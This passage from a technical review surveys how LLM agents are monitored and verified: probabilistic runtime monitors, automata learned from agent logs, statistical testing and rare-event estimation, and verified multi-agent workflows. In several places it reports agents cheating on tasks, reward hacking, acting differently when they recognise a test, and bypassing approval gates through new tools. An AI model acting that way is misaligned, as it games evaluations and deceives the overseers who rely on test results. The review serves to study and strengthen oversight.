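$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad \hat p = \tfrac{31}{184},\ n = 184,\ z = 1.96.$$

The interval is about 12% to 23%, assuming the 184 cases are independent. The true uncertainty may be larger if many of them come from the same few runs.

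An interval for each step does not by itself bound the error in the probability of a violation, so ProbGuard uses a guarantee from learning theory. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of sampled runs, the chain's probability that the agent stays safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The number of runs needed depends on how strongly the chain amplifies small errors in its step probabilities. Suppose that at each step a car has 8 chances in a million of crashing and 8 in a million of arriving, and otherwise stays in the same state. It eventually crashes with probability one half. If the estimate for crashing at each step is too low by 4 in a million, the computed probability of eventually crashing drops to one third.

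For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. Amplification made this form of the guarantee impractical for driving, so Wang and colleagues used plain frequencies there, with a narrower guarantee that requires 185 to 1,016 runs. Their experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so, as they acknowledge, the guarantee applies to none of the chains they tested, and the results must be judged without it.

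While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both responses on a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Monitor | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
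| Stops the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting cut unsafe runs by 94%, but mostly by stopping nearly all runs. Without a monitor, the rates of unsafe runs and completed tasks add up to 100%, so every run apparently ended in either a violation or a completed task. At a threshold of 0.9, only 13% of runs ended in one of these ways. A monitor that stopped the other 87% at random would leave about 5.3% unsafe runs and 7.7% completed tasks. Warnings produced fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.5. However, the chain describes an agent that receives no warnings, so its predictions may not hold once a warning is in the prompt.

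The second experiment used Apollo, a driving system that contains neural networks but no language model, in seven simulated scenarios that end in a crash or a traffic violation. Some of the traffic rules set a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light. Wang and colleagues handled these deadlines by running a countdown alongside the chain, much as a LOTOS tester runs alongside a system. They measured how long before each violation the first warning came, and how often the monitor raised an alarm in safe runs.

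| Threshold | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms in safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The monitor warned before every violation at every threshold. But the 38.66-second warning comes from a threshold that also raised an alarm in every safe run, so an alarm at that threshold doesn't distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

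### Do a few states suffice?

ProbGuard relies on an expert to choose its states, while three other studies derive theirs from the logs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) presents TraceToChain, which groups similar steps and fits a chain that ends in success or failure. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) recovers the strategy of an agent that tests computers for security flaws. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds automata from public logs of agents that fix software, browse websites and serve customers.

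| Study | Two histories share a state if | Data | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran-Truong and Le | their last steps fall in the same cluster | seven synthetic sets of 400 runs | 5 or 6 |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | they have the same label and no detected difference in what follows | 20 runs on each of 12 machines | 57 and 41 in two examples |
| Cho and colleagues | their last activity is the same | twelve public datasets | 7 to 43 |

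TraceToChain answers questions about step limits. Let $Q$ hold the probabilities of moving between unfinished states and $r$ the probabilities of succeeding from each of them at the next step. The probability of success within $d$ steps from state $s_0$ is then the $s_0$ entry of

$$(I - Q^d)(I - Q)^{-1} r.$$

Suppose an agent that is planning calls a tool with probability 0.8, succeeds with probability 0.1 and fails with probability 0.1. After a tool call, it returns to planning with probability 0.5, succeeds with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.1. Starting from planning, it has a 58.8% chance of succeeding within four steps and a 70% chance of eventually succeeding.

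Such answers are reliable only if the present state contains everything relevant about the past. Tran-Truong and Le apply two tests: one compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success, and the other checks whether a chain that also remembers the previous state fits better, after a penalty for its additional parameters. They tried both on 15 synthetic datasets in which the next state depended on the last two states. The first test rejected the simpler chain on none of the datasets and the second rejected it on all 15, so a chain can predict success times well even when the next state depends on more than the present one.

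They then fitted chains to half of each of the seven sets in the table and compared them with the other half. The predicted and observed probabilities of success within a given number of steps never differed by more than 5.3 percentage points. But they had generated these runs from Markov chains, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists. They state that it does not prove real agents behave like Markov chains.

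The logs that Cho and colleagues studied suggest that an agent's last activity accounts for most of the predictability of its next one, but that earlier activities also help. The researchers measured the average number of bits an ideal code would need for the next activity, so lower numbers mean better prediction. For SWE-agent, which fixes bugs in code repositories, the average was 2.85 bits using only overall activity frequencies, 1.07 using the automaton's state, and 0.69 using the state and up to seven earlier activities. Adding states to the automaton can capture more of this history, but leaves fewer observations for each state. One classic algorithm produced automata with up to tens of thousands of states, which predicted worse than overall frequencies.

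Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use an algorithm that arranges all runs in a tree and merges branches whose continuations look alike. Two histories that end with the same action can therefore stay separate if different things follow them in the logs. But 20 runs of at most 20 turns give a 57-state model at most about seven recorded steps per state on average. With so little data, the algorithm misses many real differences and merges states that should stay apart.

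Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the learned chains to guide weaker language models on the same machines, but did not check the chains' probabilities against new runs. Unaided, one small model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts. When a program tracked the small model's position in the learned chain and suggested one action at a time, the model succeeded in 23. The chains evidently captured useful sequences of actions, but they could do that without accurate probabilities. The researchers leave probabilistic model checking of these chains to future work.

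Cho and colleagues also found that knowing which steps are possible does little to predict whether an agent will fail. Their automata allowed at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs, and the share allowed was no better than guessing at separating failed runs from successful ones. A classifier did much better using information about each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how many errors occurred there and how improbable its steps were. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranked the failed one as riskier 80% of the time for SWE-agent and 94% of the time on the dataset where it did best.

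On a customer-service benchmark, a single automaton built from the logs of four language models allowed every step the four models took. Cho and colleagues infer that the software around the agents shapes the possible sequences of steps more than the model does. The automaton's full coverage is weak evidence for this, because it was built from all four sets of logs. Automata built separately for each model provide better evidence, since they shared 80% to 92% of their transitions.

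None of these automata over-approximates the agent. Cho and colleagues delete most transitions that occur only once in the logs, which helps prediction but may remove a step that a safety check should find. They calculate that 693 runs are enough to see all 51 transitions of the SWE-agent automaton with 95% probability, if each occurs in at least 1% of runs. If the rarest occurs in one run in 100,000, the same formula gives about 693,000 runs.

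### What an exhaustive check inherits

A model checker examines every state of an estimated chain and solves its equations exactly, but any errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the result. In the lock example, suppose the 10% chance of taking S first came from 20 cases in 200. The 95% interval for that chance is 6.6% to 14.9%, so the deadlock probability under the worst scheduler could be anywhere from 12% to 25%. The checker would still report 18%, without showing this range.

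Steps that never appear in the logs are more dangerous. If an agent made no unapproved payment in 1,000 independent visits to a state, a chain based on plain frequencies omits that payment, and the checker reports the violation as impossible. At 95% confidence, the same data are compatible with a probability as high as 0.3% per visit, which gives a 45% chance of at least one unapproved payment over 200 visits.

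More data of the same kind will not correct a wrong choice of states. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success at each attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent stops when it succeeds or after three attempts, and the modeller represents every attempt by a single state, "trying". Over many runs, about 33% of attempts succeed. The chain therefore gives an agent allowed ten attempts a 1.8% chance of failing every time. The true figure is 17.4%, because an agent that keeps failing is probably working on a hard task. A million runs would give the same wrong prediction with a narrower interval around it. Wang and colleagues note that their guarantee also covers sampling error but not a poor choice of predicates.

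Leaving some choices open does not fully solve the problem either, because the figure of 0.18 for the worst scheduler assumes that each agent still obeys the lock order with probability 0.9 under that scheduler. If the logs come from agents that ran one after another, they contain no case in which one agent chose while the other held a lock. The worst scheduler creates that situation, so the logs give no evidence that the 0.9 estimate applies there.

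## Statistical verification: what sampled runs can establish

Statistical verification involves running the deployment many times, recording whether each run satisfied a property, and inferring from the counts the probability that a run satisfies it. This requires no model of the agents, and because it counts the outcomes of whole runs, it avoids the choice of states that can distort an estimated Markov chain. The result applies to later use only if the deployment then behaves as it did in the recorded runs.

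### Fixed samples and confidence intervals

Researchers in formal methods call this approach statistical model checking. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that it mainly needs a system that can run repeatedly and a property that a finite run can settle. A liveness property such as "every request gets an answer" therefore needs a deadline, for example 50 steps. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states, so the method works on systems far too large for an exhaustive search.

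The simplest procedure fixes the number of runs $n$ in advance. If $k$ of them fail, the estimate of the failure probability is $k/n$, and a confidence interval expresses its uncertainty. A 95% interval should contain the true probability in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment, whatever that probability is. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that several common formulas, including Wilson's, fall short of 95% for some probabilities. It recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which never falls short. The upper end of this interval is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the one at which $k$ or more would. For the 20 dining-philosopher episodes without a deadlock, the upper end is 16.8%, slightly above the 16.1% that Wilson's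 formula gives.

Precise estimates need many runs. A bound from 1959, which several tools still use, guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating the probability of failure to within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires 18,445 runs under Hoeffding's inequality. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, 9,701 are enough even in the worst case, when about half the runs fail.

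### Tests that stop early

Runs of language-model agents take time and money, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Budde and colleagues show that it is unsound to recompute the confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, because luck in the early runs affects both the estimate and its apparent precision. If $k$ of $n$ runs fail, the textbook interval has a half-width of $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p = k/n$, and this is zero as long as no run has failed. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing its first 20 runs, and a tester who stopped there would report a failure probability of exactly zero. Of the ten tools in their survey that let users set the precision instead of the number of runs, only two used a sound method by default.

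Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s stops early without this flaw. It decides between an acceptable failure probability $p_0$ and an unacceptable one $p_1 > p_0$. After $m$ runs with $d$ failures, the tester computes how much better $p_1$ explains the record than $p_0$ does:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{d}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{m-d}.$$

Let $\alpha$ be the tolerated probability of rejecting an acceptable agent and $\beta$ that of accepting an unacceptable one. The tester rejects the agent once $\Lambda \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$, accepts it once $\Lambda \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise samples another run. The actual error probabilities then sum to at most $\alpha+\beta$. If the true probability lies between $p_0$ and $p_1$, either verdict is allowed.

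*AgentAssay* (2026) applies this test to agents, with the example values $p_0 = 0.1$, $p_1 = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Each failure then doubles $\Lambda$ and each success multiplies it by 8/9. The tester rejects the agent when $\Lambda$ reaches 18 and accepts it when $\Lambda$ falls to about 0.105, so five failures in a row are enough for rejection and 20 successes in a row for acceptance. *AgentAssay* puts the average test at about 52 runs for an agent that fails 10% of the time and 34 for one that fails 20% of the time. Wald's standard approximation gives about 54 in both cases, roughly half of what a fixed sample with the same error limits needs.

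### Records without failures

For a serious failure, such as a payment without approval, testers usually hope to see none at all. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, then $n$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure probability of $p$ or more at 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

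For $p = 1\%$ the right-hand side is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 runs without a failure. For $p = 0.1\%$ it is 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates trained control policies, solves the same formula for $p$, so that $n$ runs without a failure give an upper limit of $1-\delta^{1/n}$ at confidence $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence this is close to $3/n$, an approximation called the rule of three. The plan for *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses this rule with a few hundred runs per condition to support claims of damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

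The 95% means that an agent with a failure probability of 1% or more would get through 299 runs without a failure at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the agent is safe. The test can also reject good agents, since one with a true failure probability of 0.1% would fail at least once in 299 runs about 26% of the time.

A tester who allows one failure from the start needs 473 runs to support the same 1% limit. A tester who plans 299 runs and sees one failure cannot validly extend the test to 473. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5.0% chance of passing the original test and a further 2.6% chance of passing through the extension, so the total error probability is 7.6% instead of 5%.

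Below a certain failure rate, a clean record is hardly evidence at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model causes harm at rate $p$ with the hypothesis that the rate is half as high. A clean record of $n$ runs multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

With 520 runs, the size of a well-known public benchmark, this factor is 0.07 for a rate of 1%, 0.77 for 0.1%, and 0.997 for 0.001%. In the last case, the tester has learned almost nothing. Even 100,000 clean runs cannot halve the odds if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

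Kaur also shows that better tests can provide more evidence than longer ones. Suppose a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about the same reduction as 4,400 clean runs give when the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. But the tester has to know both success rates. If the attack worked equally well on safe and unsafe models, its failure would be no evidence.

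### One failure in a million

Ruling out a failure probability of one in a million takes 2,995,731 runs without a failure. Rates this low matter for widely used agents. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with a billion users, even one failure in a billion runs can add up to many failures.

Importance sampling makes failures more common during the test and then corrects for this. The tester replaces the agent's policy $\pi$ with a more failure-prone policy $\pi'$, runs the system $n$ times, and estimates

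$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failed runs}}\ \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi'(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$ and $h_t$ its history. If the altered agent fails in 100 of 1,000 runs and the average product in those runs is 0.00001, the estimate is one in a million. The probabilities of the tools' and users' responses cancel, provided that they respond in the same way to both policies.

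Other methods leave the policy unchanged and focus sampling on partial runs that are more likely to end in failure. In multilevel splitting, the tester defines intermediate stages on the way to a failure, copies the runs that reach each stage, and multiplies the estimated chances of getting from one stage to the next. If there are six stages and the chance of reaching each from the one before is one in ten, the failure has a one-in-a-million chance, but a few hundred runs per stage are enough to estimate each chance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts this idea to language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations to judge which unfinished outputs are more likely to end in failure, and samples more from those.

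These methods cover less than a test of a whole deployment would. Importance sampling needs the probability of every action, which outsiders often can't get. If $\pi'$ rarely produces a kind of failure that $\pi$ produces, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error won't be visible in the data. Importance sampling also has trouble with long runs, because the product has a factor for every step. If each factor is independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the product still averages 1, but its variance after 100 steps is about five billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimates the probability of failure for one fixed prompt, whereas users of a deployment send millions of different ones.

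### A statistical model checker with a language model inside

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) measures the resources statistical model checking needs when a simulation includes a language model. It applies MultiVeStA, a statistical model checker that can control almost any simulator, to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Here, about 320 agents from two groups live on a grid of 400 cells. An agent is happy if at least 70% of its neighbours belong to its own group, and an unhappy agent moves to a random empty cell.

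The researchers changed a single agent so that it gave a language model its neighbours' descriptions of themselves instead of comparing group labels. Each description was either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". They told the model in its prompt that the agent liked only blue or only red, and the model had to call one of two tools for each neighbour to count it as similar or different. Ordinary code then computed whether the agent was happy and moved it if necessary.

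Blando and colleagues first tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on short examples, with the temperature set to zero. The two smallest models chose wrong tools, made too few calls or got stuck. The versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters passed all 24 checks. These checks involved at most three neighbours, whereas an agent on the grid can have eight.

MultiVeStA then estimated the average share of happy agents at each of 60 steps, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.1 wide. It stopped after 20 simulations for both the original version and the version with the language model. The original took about 2 seconds in total, while the language model version took 8,917 seconds because each simulation made 61 calls of about 7.3 seconds. In both versions, the share of happy agents rose from about 65% to nearly 100%, and statistical tests found no difference.

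This is weak evidence that the language model worked correctly. One agent's happiness changes the share by only about 0.3 percentage points, so an agent that was always wrong could easily have gone undetected. Budde and colleagues also list MultiVeStA among the tools that by default stop sampling once the confidence interval looks narrow, so the stated 95% confidence level is approximate.

Twenty simulations were enough to estimate the average share of happy agents because it varied little between runs. For a failure that either occurs or doesn't in a given run, 20 runs without one would only rule out failure probabilities above 13.9%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out lower probabilities would take many more runs, at 446 seconds each.

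| Failure probability to rule out at 95% confidence | Runs without a failure | Time, one run after another |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 37 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 155 days |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 42 years |

Testers can run independent simulations in parallel, so a thousand machines would reduce 42 years to about 15 days. But this simulation has only one language-model agent. If all 320 agents called the model one after another at the same speed, even 20 simulations would take 33 days.

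### Conditions on the inference

The formula $(1-p)^n$ assumes that every run has the same failure probability and that no run affects another. To apply the result to a deployment, the tester must also assume that failure is no more likely there than in the tests.

**Independent runs.** Suppose a faulty version of a tool is in use on one day in a hundred and makes every run fail on that day. The overall failure probability is 1%. A tester who does all 299 runs on a single day will see no failures with probability 99%, compared with 5% if the runs were independent, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the failure probability is below 1%. Repeating the same prompts has a similar effect. Blando and colleagues' 24 checks used only eight different combinations of message and role, and at temperature zero the repetitions added little information. Runs also aren't independent if the agents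 keep notes between them, unless the tester resets their memory.

The result applies only to the model, prompts, tools and permissions that were tested, because a change to any of them can change the failure probability. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no test can bound later failures if an attacker can leave the system alone until it passes and then interfere while nobody is monitoring it. The test's error guarantee still holds, but only for the period of the test.

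The tasks, users and tool responses in the sampled runs must come from the same distribution as in later use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to achieve this by reusing real conversations. They took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how the new model would behave after release. They later compared these forecasts with what it did.

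The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently, so a bigger sample would not have helped. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. On the main score the researchers had chosen in advance, the simulation did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although it was usually more accurate for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

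**A known scheduler.** Legay and Delahaye warn that sampling does not work for models that combine random choices with open ones, because a simulator must settle every open choice before it can run. In the probabilistic version of the two-lock example, a tester whose software runs the agents one after the other never sees a deadlock. After 299 runs, the tester could rule out a deadlock rate of 1% under that schedule, but under the worst scheduler the same agents deadlock in 18% of runs.

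Testers can sample the scheduler too, but only if they know how often each order of events will occur. In an experiment with standard benchmark models, Budde and colleagues made every open choice uniformly at random. For the two locks, uniform choice gives the right answer if the scheduler also chooses with equal probability, and a wrong one for most other schedulers. When the order of events depends on network delays, testers should run the deployment's own scheduling software under realistic load. When an attacker can influence the order, testers need to find the worst case, which random sampling won't do reliably.

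### Agents that recognise tests

A learned agent can also violate these conditions itself by detecting that it is being tested and behaving differently. Suppose it detects a share $s$ of the tests and never fails in those, but otherwise fails with probability $p$. The tester then measures $(1-s)p$ instead of $p$. If $s = 0.9$, a record of 299 runs without a failure is compatible with a failure probability of almost 10% in deployment. If the agent detects every test, the record puts no limit on $p$.

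Evidence is mixed on how much awareness of being tested changes an agent's behaviour. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports tentative results from a task that tempts agents to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the task included a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% without the sentence and 53% with it. Earlier studies, summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), found effects that differed in size and even direction between models.

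Agents can also look worse in tests than they really are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose raised its success rate substantially if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

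A tester therefore cannot correct for a model's recognition of tests with a fixed factor. It is better to make tests hard to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that replies in real conversations showed awareness of being tested far less often than replies in traditional evaluations, and about as often as replies in actual use. Some evaluators draw no conclusion when they can't rule out that the model recognised the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

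### Clean sheets and checkpoints

Even when the test runs meet every condition, a tester may need to draw a conclusion about more than a single run. Developers want to know whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure, if it can try many times. Complete successes are rare, so in 2024 Google DeepMind researchers divided such tasks into ordered milestones. They started the agent at each milestone, with the earlier ones already done, and let it try ten times. On a task with four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models failed every unaided attempt.

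Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what such a record, which they call a clean sheet, implies about a campaign of $B$ attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. They found that the answer depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails. Under *full reset*, each failure sends it back to the beginning. Under *full retention*, it loses only the attempt and keeps every milestone it has passed.

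Let $p_1, \dots, p_4$ be the agent's chances of passing the four milestones. It fails all 40 tests with probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{4}(1-p_i)^{10}.$$

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work at 97.5% confidence, so they consider all values of $p_1, \dots, p_4$ for which this probability is at least 2.5%. Among these, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when the four values are equal, at

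$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/40} \approx 8.8\%.$$

The chance of four successes in a row is then $p^4$, or about 0.006%.

Under full reset, the agent needs four consecutive successes. Such a sequence can begin at $B-3$ places among $B$ attempts, so the probability of completing the task is at most $(B-3)\,p^4$. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The bound slightly overestimates the risk because it also includes sequences that begin partway through the chain of milestones. A computer-assisted search over all values compatible with the record raised the limit to 185 attempts.

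Under full retention, the four successes can come at any time, so with equal chances the agent completes the task if at least four of its $B$ attempts succeed. For $p = 8.8\%$, the probability of this is 0.8% with ten attempts and 1.2% with eleven, so the same record supports the 1% limit for only ten attempts. With 169 attempts, an agent that kept its progress and had these chances would finish with a probability above 99.9%.

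Collecting more evidence is also much more expensive if the agent keeps its progress. For four milestones and a risk limit $\varepsilon$, the number of failed test attempts needed at 97.5% confidence is approximately

$$\ln 40 \cdot \left(\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/4} \text{ under full reset}, \qquad \ln 40 \cdot \frac{B}{(24\,\varepsilon)^{1/4}} \text{ under full retention},$$

when both $\varepsilon$ and the milestone chances are small. To keep the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, the tester needs about 1,200 failed attempts under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. If checkpoints save progress only at some milestones, the best plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the stretches' milestones that the agent is still unlikely to get through within its budget.

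In a process model, the two rules differ only in the state that a `fail` step leads to. Ordinary code can determine that state, for example by deleting the agent's files and memory after every failure. A checker can then prove that progress does not survive a failure, provided the agent cannot store it anywhere else. The 40 test attempts cannot show this, because each one starts from a state that the tester prepared.

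The calculation also assumes, without testing it, that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher in deployment than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. It can fail if the agent learns from its failures, or if it reaches a milestone by its own route and understands its own work better than the files a tester prepared. If the chance of passing each of the four milestones were twice as high in deployment as the tests allowed for, the bound for 169 attempts under full reset would rise from 1% to 16%. The model also assumes that the agent cannot take shortcuts that skip a milestone.

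It is not enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent can pass each one only if a leaked password works, which happens in 9% of campaigns. Testing each milestone separately, with a fresh password each time, would give a 9% chance of passing. If passing one milestone were independent of passing the other, an agent with two attempts would finish 0.81% of the time. In deployment the agent uses the same password for both, so it finishes 9% of the time, about eleven times as often.

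## Enforced protocols and agents that change

An agent usually changes after someone checks it. Developers retrain its model, rewrite its instructions and connect new tools, and the agent itself collects notes and reads new documents. Any of these changes can make an earlier failure rate wrong, and some can also invalidate a proof. One response is to prove properties of the ordinary software around the agent, which developers can hold fixed while the agent changes.

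### How an agent changes

A model's weights change when its developer trains it further or replaces it with a newer model. Quantization also changes them by storing them with fewer digits to save money. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out that outputs can change even when the weights do not, because of different graphics chips, compiler settings or a routing error that sends requests to a misconfigured server. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

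New instructions can matter as much as new weights. In the hospital task described earlier, naming a safety lead raised the teams' score by 26 points with the same models. An agent that keeps notes between tasks also starts each run with a different history. Reading something does not change the policy, because the policy is a function of the history, but it can have a large effect on behaviour. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat in a shared record raised GPT-4.1's cheating from 9% to 86%.

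| Change | Effect on a proof | Effect on statistical results |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or instructions | none if the proof used the unconstrained process; otherwise the model may lack actions that the agent now takes | failure rates and estimated chains describe the old agent |
| New or altered tools | effects may bypass the modelled gates, get the wrong label, or happen in several steps instead of one | the same |
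| Stored memory | notes that several agents can read add a channel, which breaks a proof that no path of influence exists | runs are no longer independent, and the failure rate may drift |
| New material in the context | none if the model covers every history; a bound on improbable actions may fail | the results hold only for the kinds of task and text in the sample |

A proof that left out improbable actions may no longer hold after the agent's weights change, because the new policy may take those actions often. New tools can invalidate even a proof that used the unconstrained process. For example, an agent given a command shell may be able to make payments that bypass the gate `pay`.

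### ZipperGen: from a global workflow to local programs

Bollig and colleagues built ZipperGen, a Python system that verifies the coordination between agents and treats the agents' models as replaceable parts. It works in five steps.

1. A developer writes one global workflow for all participants. It consists of messages between participants, actions by single participants, branches and loops.
2. Each action has declared types for its inputs and outputs, for example a text as input and a yes-or-no answer as output. An action may be a call to a language model, a tool call or a person's decision. The proof treats it as opaque and uses nothing about it except the types.
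3. Each branch and each loop names one participant as its decider. Only values that this participant holds can settle the decision.
4. A translator generates a local program for each participant. It keeps the statements that involve the participant and adds control messages, with which a decider announces each decision to everyone else who appears in that branch or loop.
5. The software runs all the local programs at once and connects them with queues that preserve the order of messages.

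In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a person should review it. The reviewer sends any critique to an orchestrator. An executor carries out the plan in either case and sends the result to the orchestrator, which then writes a summary. The reviewer and the executor work at the same time, so the result may arrive before the critique. If the orchestrator processed whatever came first, it could reach a state from which the workflow cannot finish correctly. The planner prevents this by sending a control message that tells the orchestrator whether to wait for a critique first.

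The executor in this workflow does not wait for the review, so a plan can take effect before anyone has read it. ZipperGen preserves the order the developer specifies, but it cannot determine whether that order is safe. To make execution depend on approval, the developer has to place the executor's action after the reviewer's answer.

A smaller example shows that control messages are sometimes unavoidable. Participant A tosses a coin repeatedly and stops at the first tails. Participant B must perform one step for each of A's tosses. A sends B no other messages, so nothing that B can observe reveals how often A has tossed. In LOTOS, the two local programs with control messages are roughly

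```
process A [more, done, toss] :=
     i; more; toss; A [more, done, toss]
  [] i; done; exit
endproc

process B [more, done, step] :=
     more; step; B [more, done, step]
  [] done; exit
endproc
```

and they run as `A [more, done, toss] |[more, done]| B [more, done, step]`. A makes an internal choice and B an external one, so B always follows A's decision. Without the gates `more` and `done`, B would have to guess when to stop, and A might toss three times while B took five steps. ZipperGen's queues differ from LOTOS gates in that A can run several tosses ahead of B.

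Bollig and colleagues prove that the generated programs match the workflow. Every complete run of the workflow becomes a run of the programs once the control messages are added, and deleting those messages from any complete run of the programs gives back a run of the workflow. Because this result covers only complete runs, it does not exclude deadlock. A separate theorem does, by establishing that every partial run of the programs can be extended to a complete one. The difficult case in its proof arises when some participants start the next stage of a workflow while others are still in the previous one. Bollig and colleagues show that the previous stage can always finish in a way that fits whatever has already happened in the next. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified all these results. The proofs cover every well-typed workflow, so a new one requires no state-space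 search.

The theorems assume that every loop ends and do not cover calls that never return. If the reviewer never answers, the orchestrator waits forever. The partial run still counts as extendable under the theorem, because the answer arrives in some longer run. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work and make no claim about fairness. A developer could wrap each call in code that returns "no answer" after a deadline, but would then have to write a branch for that value and decide what to do with late replies.

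Deadlock freedom is also weak evidence that the work is correct. In a small test, language models wrote ZipperGen workflows that divided an arithmetic problem among three calculators. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, produced ten workflows that all passed the checks on the first attempt and ran to the end. Four returned the wrong number because they misapplied the prompt's rule for division by zero.

### Choices that depend on who comes first

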